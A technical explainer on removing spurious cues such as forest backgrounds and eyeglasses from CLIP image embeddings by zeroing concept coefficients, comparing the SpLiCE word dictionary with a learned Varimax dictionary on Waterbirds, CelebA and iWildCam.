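# Removing spurious concepts from vision-language embeddings by setting concept coefficients to zero

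## Image embeddings, spurious cues and worst-group accuracy

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the best-known example, turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers, called its image embedding, and turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, so that a program can compare the two geometrically. These comparisons can be used for classification and image search without further training. Because the embedding describes the whole image, a photograph of a duck in a wood yields a vector that mixes the duck with the trees, the light and the framing, and a classifier that uses this vector may rely on the trees rather than the duck. One remedy is to write the vector as a weighted sum of concepts, set the weights of the unwanted concepts to zero, and rebuild the vector from the rest.

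### Images and texts in one space

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to the same vector space. They were trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP*, 2024). In each training step, the model computes the similarity of every image in a batch with every text in it. Each row of the resulting matrix then serves as a classification task, in which the model has to pick the text that belongs to a given image (*Generative Models*, 2026). Each column is the same task in reverse. There are 32,768 candidates per step in the original CLIP paper (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false pairs. It uses no other signal, so nothing marks which part of the image the caption describes.

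The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$:

$$\cos(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is just their dot product. Zero-shot classification, which means classification with no training on the task, needs little more than this formula. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a waterbird", the text encoder turns the $K$ sentences into embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$, and the prediction is the class whose text lies closest to the image:

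$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k}\,\cos(x,t_k)$$

CLIP also scales the cosine similarities by a temperature and applies a softmax to get probabilities, but neither step changes which class scores highest.

If the embedding $x$ of a waterbird image has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the text embedding $t_{\text{water}}$ for "waterbird" and 0.26 with $t_{\text{land}}$ for "landbird", CLIP classifies the image as a landbird. The margin is the first score minus the second, here −0.01, and with two classes its sign determines the prediction. When the text embeddings have length 1, the margin is proportional to $x\cdot(t_{\text{water}}-t_{\text{land}})$, which is linear in $x$. So if $x$ is a sum of parts, each part contributes a separate term to the margin.

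A concept decomposition supplies such a sum:

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j C_j+r$$

The vectors $C_j$ form the concept dictionary, with one direction per concept. They are either the embeddings of words from a fixed list or directions that an algorithm learns from the images. The coefficient $a_j$ is the weight of concept $j$ in this image, and the residual $r$ is the part of the embedding that the dictionary does not reproduce. For example, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 concepts to describe embeddings of 512 numbers.

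Suppose for the misread waterbird the bird concepts add 0.02 to the margin, a forest concept subtracts 0.03, and everything else cancels out. The bird concepts alone would have given the right classification. Zeroing a coefficient means setting $a_j$ to 0 for an unwanted concept, here the forest, before rebuilding the embedding from the other concepts.

### Groups, the worst group and the gap

The forest in this example is a spurious cue: a feature that correlates with the label in some data but does not define the class. A duck remains a duck in a wood. To measure how far a classifier leans on such a cue, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, crossed the label with the cue. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and each group gets its own accuracy. With $w_g$ as the weight of group $g$, the three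 usual figures are

$$\text{average}=\sum_g w_g\,\text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{worst-group}=\min_g \text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{gap}=\text{average}-\text{worst-group}$$

Here is an invented classifier. The accuracies are made up; the shares are roughly those of the Waterbirds dataset, which comes up again below.

| Group | Accuracy | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 73% | 39% |
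| Landbird on water | 80% | 4% | 39% |
| Waterbird on land | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Waterbird on water | 96% | 22% | 11% |

This classifier averages 97.1% accuracy on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land is 50%, no better than chance. That group makes up 1% of the images, so its errors lower the average by only half a point. The failure shows only in the worst-group accuracy and the 47.1-point gap between it and the average.

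Real classifiers can have high average accuracy and much lower accuracy on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on Waterbirds until it fitted every training image. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

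Zero-shot CLIP also has low worst-group accuracy. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 84.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% on Waterbirds for ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP models. This classifier was not trained on Waterbirds, so the imbalance in that dataset's training images cannot have caused the failure. If the background is to blame, CLIP learned to rely on it from the web images and captions it was trained on.

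The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a poor guide on its own, because a method can narrow it by getting worse at the easy groups. In the same paper, the smaller ViT-B/32 has a gap of 27.6 points, against 39.1 for ViT-L/14, but its average accuracy (69.1%) and worst-group accuracy (41.5%) are both lower than the larger model's.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection with species labels and pixel-level outlines, and pasting them onto scenes from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The waterbird class contains seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species are landbirds. Water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training split, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds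 and 95% of landbirds appear on land backgrounds.

Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The 95% rule implies about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,490 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water. *AIM* (2025) also describes a harder version of Waterbirds whose training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds, so it matters which version a paper uses.

Unlike the training split, the test split puts half of each kind of bird on each background. It uses CUB's official test images, which number 5,794 according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). If the mix of birds is the same as in training, each background has roughly 2,200 landbirds and between 600 and 700 waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because the training mix would leave only about 70 waterbirds on land in the test split, and each mistake would then move that group's accuracy by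 more than a percentage point.

The drawback is that half of the landbirds in the balanced test split appear against water, and a plain average over the test images reflects that mix. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute each group's accuracy on the test split and weight the four figures by the groups' shares in the *training* data. This recovers the average that the classifier would reach on images drawn like its training images. The weights affect the average and its gap to worst-group accuracy, but not worst-group accuracy itself. The invented classifier in the table averages 97.1% with training weights and 85.9% without them, so its gap drops from 47 points to 36. Comparing gaps across papers therefore requires knowing which average each paper used. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, the size of the training split, and an average over those images reflects the training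 shares without reweighting.

Some labels are also unreliable, because some of the Places photographs already contain birds. If a sparrow is pasted onto a lake with ducks, the image is labelled "landbird" although it also contains waterbirds, and a classifier that answers "waterbird" is marked wrong. Birds already in a photograph tend to belong in that scene, so this error should fall mostly on the two groups where bird and background disagree, and worst-group accuracy depends on those groups. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) regenerated the dataset without such backgrounds for this reason in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. Their worst-group accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with those on the original images. Their averages are not directly comparable either, because they average over groups. With all four groups weighted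 equally, the classifier in the table averages 81.3%.

CUB itself has wrong species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* used a corrected version and dropped 119 training and 133 test images whose true species was not among CUB's 200. These errors matter less for Waterbirds, because a wrong species label does harm only when it causes a waterbird to be labeled a landbird, or vice versa.

### CelebA and iWildCam

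CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the usual test, the label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious cue is gender as recorded by the "Male" attribute. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or under 1%. The ResNet50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group. Wu and Cai measured 72.8% worst-group accuracy for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14, which leaves less room for an edit to improve it. The test split keeps its natural imbalance because the dataset consists of real photographs, and extra images of blond men could not be manufactured. Zhao and colleagues use eyeglasses instead of gender as the cue, so their worst-group figures are not comparable with the usual ones.

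iWildCam is closer to the conditions a field biologist faces than Waterbirds, an artificial dataset with one cue chosen by its makers. It is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection assembled because robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to real ones. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The task is to identify the animal in each photograph from 182 classes, including "empty".

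A camera trap photographs the same clearing thousands of times, and the same few species pass through it, so the background predicts the animal quite well at that location but is useless for prediction elsewhere. Koh and colleagues therefore split the data by camera. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 traps, and the main test set has 42,791 images from 48 traps not used in training. With 182 classes and many locations, the data do not fit a simple four-group division, and the benchmark does not use worst-group accuracy.

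It uses macro F1 instead. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of images classified as "ocelot" that show one) and recall (the share of ocelot images that the classifier finds). Macro F1 averages these scores, giving every class the same weight, however rare. Koh and colleagues chose it because endangered species are rare by definition and matter most to the people who run the cameras. Plain accuracy is easy to inflate because about 34% of the images in the full dataset are empty. A program that always answers "empty" would be about 34% accurate on that mix, but its macro F1 would be about 0.3 out of 100 if all the classes occur.

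The two scores also fall by different amounts at new locations. The macro F1 of Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50 baseline fell from 47.0 on new photographs from familiar cameras to 31.0 on unseen cameras, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Some of the remaining error comes from incorrect labels. Some ecologists label a whole burst of frames with one animal, including frames in which it has already left, while others label each frame separately. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also attributes most of the label errors to annotation of whole videos. These errors limit every score, but Koh and colleagues find them equally common at seen and unseen locations, so they do not explain the drop.

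### Cues beside the object and cues on it

In Waterbirds, the spurious cue lies outside the bird, so one could remove it by cutting out the bird and discarding the rest of the image. This wouldn't work for CelebA, because gender is visible in the face and eyeglasses are worn on it.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, looked for this difference inside CLIP. They took a ViT-L/14 model, which cuts an image into 256 patches, clustered the patches into foreground and background, and computed how well each part matched a general text such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds, the background matched the text better than the bird did in all four groups, by an average of 0.044 in cosine similarity. On CelebA, the foreground matched better. Their explanation for the Waterbirds result is that birds vary widely in species and pose while the scenery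 behind them varies less, so the scenery became a more consistent signal for the caption during pretraining.

The direction of these differences is less reliable than the paper suggests. Clustering does not reveal which cluster is the object, so Zawish and Davy decided using the same text similarity they then measured. For datasets with a background cue, they labeled the cluster that matched the text less as the object, and for CelebA they reversed the rule. These choices almost guarantee that the background will match the text better than the object on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. The size of the difference may still be informative. Waterbirds comes with exact outlines of the birds, as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes, so a cleaner test is possible.

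Wu and Cai avoid this circularity by locating the bird or the hair with a separate segmentation model. They gave CLIP only the rest of the image and compared the resulting margin with the margin for the full image. Over 1,500 sampled images, the two margins were positively correlated on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Some of this correlation would appear even in a model that used only the bird, if the sample contained mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. This is still the better evidence of the two, and it covers both kinds of cue, since the rest of the image on CelebA includes the face.

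How well a pixel-based method works depends almost entirely on where the cue is in the image. Zeroing edits the embedding instead, where a forest and a pair of glasses are both directions, so it needs a concept vector that captures the cue and little of the class.

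## Removing glasses and forests with a fixed dictionary of words

CLIP's text encoder can supply concept vectors because it places the word "forest" in the same space as a photograph of one. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, embedded a long list of words this way and wrote each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few of the word vectors. SpLiCE needs no concept labels or training. They built it mainly to explain what an embedding contains, but they also set concept weights to zero in two experiments, removing glasses from the embeddings of CelebA portraits and forests from those of Waterbirds images.

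### From an image to a handful of words

The dictionary has 15,000 entries of one or two words, all common in the captions of LAION, a large collection of web images. Bhalla and colleagues dropped near-duplicates only when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. They did not choose the words for any particular task, so the same list can be used for portraits, birds and cars.

The CLIP model used in most of the experiments, a ViT-B/32, produces embeddings of 512 numbers. A dictionary of 15,000 vectors is overcomplete because it has far more vectors than are needed to span this space. Without constraints on the weights, the same embedding has infinitely many exact decompositions, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

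It also has to deal with a mismatch between images and texts, which occupy separate regions of CLIP's space. In a sample of photographs and captions, two images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, and so did two captions, but the average between images and captions was close to zero. Sums of word vectors would therefore miss most image embeddings. SpLiCE closes this gap by centring. It subtracts from each image embedding $x$ the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$, computed over a collection of everyday photographs called MSCOCO, and from each word embedding $t_j$ the average over the dictionary, $\mu_{\text{con}}$. Then it rescales both to length 1:

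$$z=\sigma(x-\mu_{\text{img}}),\qquad C_j=\sigma(t_j-\mu_{\text{con}}),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

After centring, all three averages are about zero. Subtracting the image average seems to remove little content, since that average decomposes into words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics". *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same centring but decomposes CLIP's weights instead of its outputs.

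The coefficients $a_j$ come from a regression in which $C$ is the matrix with the word vectors as its columns:

$$\min_{a\ge 0}\ \lVert Ca-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises the total weight on the words. If there is only one word, and its cosine similarity with the centred image is $s$, its best coefficient is $s-\lambda$ when $s$ is larger than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda=0.25$, a word with a similarity of 0.35 gets a coefficient of 0.10, and a word with a similarity of 0.20 gets a coefficient of zero. With many words, the same threshold applies to the part of the image that the other words do not cover. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ to around 0.2 or 0.3 for most datasets, which leaves 5 to 20 words per image.

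They also forbid negative coefficients. Allowing them improves the fit slightly but often adds words for things that are not in the picture. A negative weight on "wet" would not mean "dry", because CLIP does not place opposites in opposite directions. The average cosine similarity of 71 pairs of antonyms was 0.14 after centring, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of −1.

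The last step rebuilds an embedding from the words:

$$\hat x=\sigma(Ca+\mu_{\text{img}})$$

The penalty shrinks the coefficients, which makes the sum $Ca$ too short, so Bhalla and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Zeroing happens before this step. The image average is added back unedited, but it is the same for every photograph and so contains no information about any particular photograph's background.

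### What the words fail to reproduce

The rebuilt embedding points in a clearly different direction from the original. The cosine similarity between the two is often no higher with the word dictionary than with 15,000 random directions. Zhao and colleagues, who propose a competing method, also found that SpLiCE reconstructs embeddings much less faithfully than their learned concepts do when both use a similar number of concepts.

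Zero-shot classification suffers less. These are Bhalla and colleagues' accuracies on four standard image collections, with 20 to 35 words per image:

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

They call the drop minor, which is fair for three of the four. With 512 words per image, the rebuilt embeddings matched or slightly beat the originals on three other datasets, including ImageNet, but a 512-word explanation is too long for a person to take in.

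The direction may change much more than the accuracy because CLIP breaks an assumption SpLiCE makes, that an embedding depends on what an image shows and not on lighting or camera angle. Bhalla and colleagues believe that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise", which words cannot reproduce and classification does not need. Gentile and colleagues give the same explanation for their own imperfect reconstructions.

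It is probably only part of the answer. Some SpLiCE decompositions contain "macro shot" or "blackandwhite bw", so words do capture some photographic conditions. More importantly, accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary. This is because many of the classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe, so that part of the loss was content rather than noise. A merganser is a duck, so the same weakness could matter for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some error is unavoidable when a fixed dictionary cannot express the true concepts.

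### Glasses on CelebA

A user can edit a SpLiCE-based classifier in two places: the coefficients, or the weights of a linear probe trained on them. Bhalla and colleagues call the two edits equivalent, and the probe's formula makes it clear why. With $v_j$ as the probe's weight for word $j$ and $b$ as a constant, the score of an image is

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_j v_j a_j$$

Setting $a_j$ to zero in every image removes the term $v_j a_j$, and so does setting $v_j$ to zero. The two edits give each image the same score as long as the rest of the probe stays fixed, but a probe retrained after the removal could put more weight on other words. Zero-shot classification has no trained weight per word, so removing a word there requires editing the coefficients.

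On CelebA, Bhalla and colleagues set the coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then tested whether this made glasses harder to recognise without making gender harder to recognise.

| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt from words | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt after zeroing | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 0.88 |
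| Linear probe after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Rebuilding the embedding from words already lowers the score on glasses by three points, so the effect of zeroing is the difference between the second and third rows. Zeroing removes another 19 points on glasses and only one on gender. The probe loses 29 points on glasses and four on gender, so the removal is less selective for the probe. The probe is also a weak baseline, because it recognises gender less well than zero-shot classification does, despite being trained for the task.

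It is hard to tell from these accuracies how much information zeroing removed, because the accuracy of guessing depends on how many test photographs show glasses. If half did, guessing would score 0.50, and zeroing would have removed half of the zero-shot classifier's advantage over guessing and about three quarters of the probe's.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks. The zero-shot classifier relies on a text about glasses, and the edit removes a direction that comes from nearly the same text, so some drop was almost guaranteed.

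A harder test would train a new probe on the edited vectors and check whether it can still detect glasses. Bhalla and colleagues edited an existing probe instead, and its failure shows only that its old weights no longer work. That may be enough for someone who wants to stop one particular classifier from using glasses, but not for someone who gives the edited vectors to other people, who can train any model on them.

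### Forests on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the more useful test for spurious cues because the edit is meant to improve a classifier. The cue appears in the concept coefficients without any background labels. In the training split, "bamboo" has the most weight of any concept in the landbird class. Its average coefficient is 0.0196 for landbirds, 28 times the 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test split, where both kinds of bird appear equally often on land, the averages are 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds.

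Averages of this kind can also reveal a cue that nobody added deliberately. In CIFAR100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Bhalla and colleagues found "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". They checked the class's 600 images and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

For the Waterbirds edit, they trained a linear probe with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. They then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word entry containing "forest". Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 on waterbirds on land and fell from 0.98 to 0.97 on landbirds on land. If these figures come from the full test split, which has 600 to 700 waterbirds on land, the gain is about 70 to 85 birds, too many to attribute to chance.

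Bhalla and colleagues removed no water concepts and report no results for the two groups on water. Under the probe's formula, the edit changes a score only through the deleted terms, and a photograph of a gull over the sea should have little weight on "bamboo" or "forest". The probe should therefore classify landbirds on water about as accurately as before, with words like "ocean" still pushing them towards the wrong class, so the edit fixes at most half of the problem.

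That is a prediction, and it could have been tested on landbirds on water, the group whose results are missing. Deleting a word that counted in favour of "landbird" makes the answer "waterbird" more likely on every image where that word has weight. If "hiking" has some weight in photographs without forest, then part of the gain for waterbirds on land came with lower accuracy on landbirds elsewhere. Results for two of the four groups are not enough to calculate the average or the gap, or to tell which group is now the worst. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports results for all four groups after a similar removal in another kind of concept-based classifier, and also tests retraining afterwards.

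The small loss on landbirds on land is also weak evidence that the probe recognises the birds. About 77% of the training images show landbirds, so the probe's constant $b$ probably favours that class. Removing the forest words leaves $b$ unchanged, so it can keep a landbird correctly classified even if the probe has learned little about the bird itself.

Bhalla and colleagues picked the words to remove by hand, for a dataset whose makers had documented its backgrounds. An ecologist with photographs from a new camera trap would have no such documentation. She could look for words whose average coefficients differ between species, as "bamboo" does here, but would still have to decide whether each one describes the animal or the place.

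### When another word carries the cue

Even a well-chosen list can leave the cue in the embedding, because the words in an overcomplete dictionary overlap. Suppose "glasses" and "spectacles" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, just low enough for both to stay in the dictionary, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The table covers three invented photographs of people with glasses, ignoring all other words. The last two columns give the length of the word sum $Ca$ along the "glasses" direction, before any rescaling.

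| Similarity to "glasses" / "spectacles" | Coefficients | Before zeroing "glasses" | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.100 / 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.053 / 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| 0.34 / 0.35 | 0 / 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

In the first photograph, zeroing "glasses" removes the cue completely. In the second, the regression splits the weight between "glasses" and "spectacles", and almost half of the cue remains after the edit. In the third, "spectacles" has all the weight, so the edit has no effect. The photographs differ by only 0.01 in their similarity to either word, but the weights differ this much because of the penalty that keeps the explanation short. Once one word accounts for the glasses, adding the other improves the fit too little to offset the penalty.

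Words that aren't synonyms of a removed word may also carry its concept. SpLiCE decompositions consist mostly of nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that these nouns carry the meaning of adjectives and verbs; their example is "lemon", which stands in for "yellow" and "fruit". If so, setting the coefficient of "yellow" to zero would not remove the yellow implied by "lemon". Similarly, "librarian" might carry some of the concept of glasses, and "jungle" some of the concept of forest. Removing all the two-word entries containing "forest" was a sensible precaution on Waterbirds, but it doesn't cover "jungle" or "trees".

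The CelebA results are compatible with such a leak. After the edit, zero-shot classification still recognised glasses with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the probe. A zero-shot classifier responds to anything in the embedding that is similar to "glasses", including the contribution of "spectacles", whereas a probe with few non-zero weights may depend on only a couple of words. The two classifiers also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Training a new probe after the edit would settle whether the information leaks.

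One could zero every word whose similarity to "forest" exceeds some threshold. A high threshold would miss cases like "lemon", and a low one would delete words that also describe the birds. A smaller dictionary would have fewer overlapping words, but when Bhalla and colleagues cut a vocabulary from 10,000 words to 5,000, the cosine similarity of the reconstructions on CIFAR100 stayed the same while zero-shot accuracy fell.

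## Learning the concepts from the images

A dictionary learned from the images can reproduce their embeddings more closely than a word list can, and its vectors need not overlap. But the vectors have no names, so someone has to work out what each one means. Zhao and colleagues learn such a dictionary with two established statistical tools, the singular value decomposition and a rotation called Varimax. Their method needs no concept labels or further training of CLIP.

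### Four steps from embeddings to concepts

The method starts with a matrix $A$ that has one row per image and one column for each number in an embedding. For Waterbirds and the ViT-B/32 model, that makes 4,795 rows and 512 columns. The first step scales this matrix:

$$\tilde A=D_r^{-1/2}\,A\,D_c^{-1/2}$$

The diagonal matrix $D_r$ contains, for each image, the sum of the numbers in its embedding plus the average of these sums over all images. $D_c$ contains the same quantity for each column. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, applied this scaling to a table of which words occur in 300,000 New York Times articles. The table's row and column totals differ by several orders of magnitude, and scaling keeps a few extreme rows from dominating the result. The scaling suits CLIP embeddings less well because they contain negative numbers,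 so a total can be negative and have no real square root. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

The second step is a truncated singular value decomposition:

$$\tilde A\approx UDV^\top$$

The $k$ columns of $V$ are directions in the embedding space, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains the strength of each direction, and $UD$ contains each image's coordinates along these directions. No other set of $k$ directions reproduces $\tilde A$ with a smaller total squared error. In the experiments on spurious cues, $k$ is 50.

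The third step looks for a rotation $R$ of these $k$ axes that makes the coordinates as sparse as possible, meaning that each image has a few large ones and many close to zero. Varimax measures this with the following objective, where $z_{i\ell}$ is the coordinate of image $i$ on axis $\ell$ after the rotation, an entry of the matrix $UDR$:

$$v(UD,R)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_{i\ell}^4-\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right]$$

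The expression in the large brackets is the variance of the squared coordinates on one axis. It is high when a few images have large values on that axis and the rest have values near zero, and it is zero when all images have values of the same magnitude.

The last step reads off the result:

$$Z=UDR,\qquad Y=VR$$

Column $j$ of $Y$ is the concept vector $C_j$, and row $i$ of $Z$ contains the coefficients of image $i$. Because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix, $ZY^\top$ equals $UDV^\top$, so the rotation does not change the reconstruction.

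The concept vectors are at right angles to each other, so each coefficient is the dot product of the scaled embedding with the concept vector, whereas SpLiCE has to solve a regression for every image. The coefficients are sparse in a weaker sense than SpLiCE's. SpLiCE sets most coefficients to exactly zero, but after a Varimax rotation an image usually has some weight on all 50 concepts, and the weights can be negative.

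### Why singular vectors need a rotation

Singular vectors account for as much of the data as possible, and a mixture of two concepts often accounts for more than either concept alone. Suppose two photographs show butterflies, two show screws, and each has a coefficient of 1 for its own concept and 0.1 for the other. The table gives their coordinates on the two singular vectors and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

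| Axes | Butterfly photographs | Screw photographs | Varimax objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | (0.78, 0.64) | (0.78, −0.64) | 0 |
| After the rotation | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | 0.49 |

The first singular vector captures what all four photographs have in common. The second gives butterflies and screws opposite signs, so its positive and negative directions represent different concepts. Neither vector is useful for deleting the screws, because zeroing the second coordinate would make all four photographs identical. After the rotation, the screws have their own axis.

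In a scatter plot of many images, a concept appears as a streak of points running out from the origin, because most images contain little of it and a few contain a lot. Varimax rotates the axes until they lie along the streaks. Rohe and Zeng's plots of the newspaper articles and Zhao and colleagues' plot of ImageNet photographs both show these streaks.

Psychologists have rotated data in this way for most of a century, for example to separate linguistic from mathematical ability in exam results. Statisticians objected that every rotation fits the data equally well, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. Rohe and Zeng reply that this is true of Gaussian data, which form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Streaks look different as the angle changes, so they can be used to identify one rotation.

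### Testing for streaks

Varimax returns 50 axes even for a round cloud. Zhao and colleagues therefore test whether the embeddings have preferred directions at all. They take the matrix $U$ and drop its first column, which mostly reflects the average embedding. Then they rotate each image's row by its own random rotation, which keeps its length but destroys any direction that the images share. After repeating this many times, they compare the original matrix with the scrambled copies on two statistics. One is the highest value of the Varimax objective that any rotation achieves. The other is based on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

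$$\text{kurtosis}(X)=\frac{\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^2]\big)^2}$$

The statistic is the average distance of the columns' kurtosis from 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian variable. The p-value is the share of scrambled copies whose statistic is at least as high as the original's.

For ImageNet photographs, both statistics lay far outside the range of the scrambled copies. As controls, Zhao and colleagues used 10,000 vectors of random numbers and the CLIP embeddings of 10,000 images of random pixels:

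| Control | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CLIP embeddings of random images | 0.62 | 0.81 |

All four p-values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test did not find structure where there should be none. A high p-value shows only that the test failed to detect structure, though Zhao and colleagues take it as confirmation that noise has no meaningful structure. For the random images, the p-value rose with the number of singular vectors in the test. Zhao and colleagues expected this because extra vectors add noise. But without any structure, there would be no signal for the noise to obscure, so the rise suggests that CLIP's embeddings of random pixels have a slight preferred direction.

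The result for photographs is less surprising given that CLIP was trained to embed different things in different places, and a mixture of separate clusters has preferred directions. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, 2026) also models the space as a semantic mixture.

More importantly for the edit, the test produces a single result for all the axes together, so it cannot show whether concept 17 is real or whether it corresponds to anything a person would name. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the test does not handle structured noise. For instance, if one model of camera trap printed a logo on every photograph, the logo could produce a streak too.

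### When Varimax finds the true concepts

Suppose that each image really does have a coefficient for each of $k$ concepts, and that an unknown rotation has mixed them. Zhao and colleagues prove that Varimax can undo the mixing under three assumptions:

1. The images are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. Within an image, the $k$ coefficients are independent of each other.
3. Each coefficient has a kurtosis above 3, meaning heavier tails than a Gaussian.

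With $\tilde Z$ as the true coefficients minus their averages and $\tilde R^\top$ as the unknown rotation, the theorem is

$$\arg\max_R\ \mathbb E\big[v(\tilde Z\tilde R^\top,R)\big]=\{\tilde RP\}$$

where $P$ is any matrix that only reorders the axes or flips their signs. So the best rotation is $\tilde R$, which cancels the mixing and leaves the original concepts in an arbitrary order and with arbitrary signs.

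The theorem applies to the global maximum of an objective averaged over the whole distribution. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* notes that Rohe and Zeng's original result is also restricted to the global solution. A computer searching through rotations of 50 axes may stop at a lower local maximum. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) also examines the effects of more factors or lighter tails, and derives conditions under which Varimax works or fails.

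Heavy tails are a reasonable assumption for rare concepts. Rohe and Zeng prove that any coefficient that is zero in more than five sixths of the images, but not in all of them, has a kurtosis above 3. Common concepts are harder. If a coefficient is 1 in a share $p$ of the images and 0 in the rest, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3$$

This is 8.1 for a concept in 10% of the images but only 1 for a concept in half of them. In the Waterbirds training split, about 26% of the images have a water background and about 23% show a waterbird, which gives 2.2 and 2.6, both too low for the theorem. Narrower concepts such as "ocean" are rarer and could meet its condition.

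The published algorithm also omits centring the embeddings, a step the theorem requires because its proof uses coefficients with their averages subtracted. Rohe and Zeng explain that columns of independent coefficients with non-zero averages are not at right angles to each other, so a rotation alone cannot separate them.

### Correlated concepts

The second assumption, independence, is the most doubtful for removing spurious cues, because a spurious cue is by definition correlated with the label. In the Waterbirds training split, the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is about 0.87. Zhao and colleagues seem to have learned their concepts from this split, judging by their image count.

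To see what Varimax may do with such data, suppose there are only two concepts, "waterbird" and "water", and each coefficient is 1 when its concept is in the image and 0 otherwise. The table compares the Varimax objective for two choices of axes. Its first row uses two unrelated concepts for contrast.

| Images | One axis per concept | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent concepts, each in 10% of images | 0.18 | 0.11 |
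| "Waterbird" and "water" as in the Waterbirds training split | 0.37 | 0.69 |

When the concepts are independent, Varimax correctly selects one axis per concept. With the Waterbirds mix, it selects the rotated axes. One represents "waterbird on water", and the other is non-zero only for the 5% of images in which the bird and background don't match. Subtracting the averages first changes the scores but not which axes Varimax selects. Setting the "waterbird on water" coefficient to zero would remove much of the information about the bird as well as the water.

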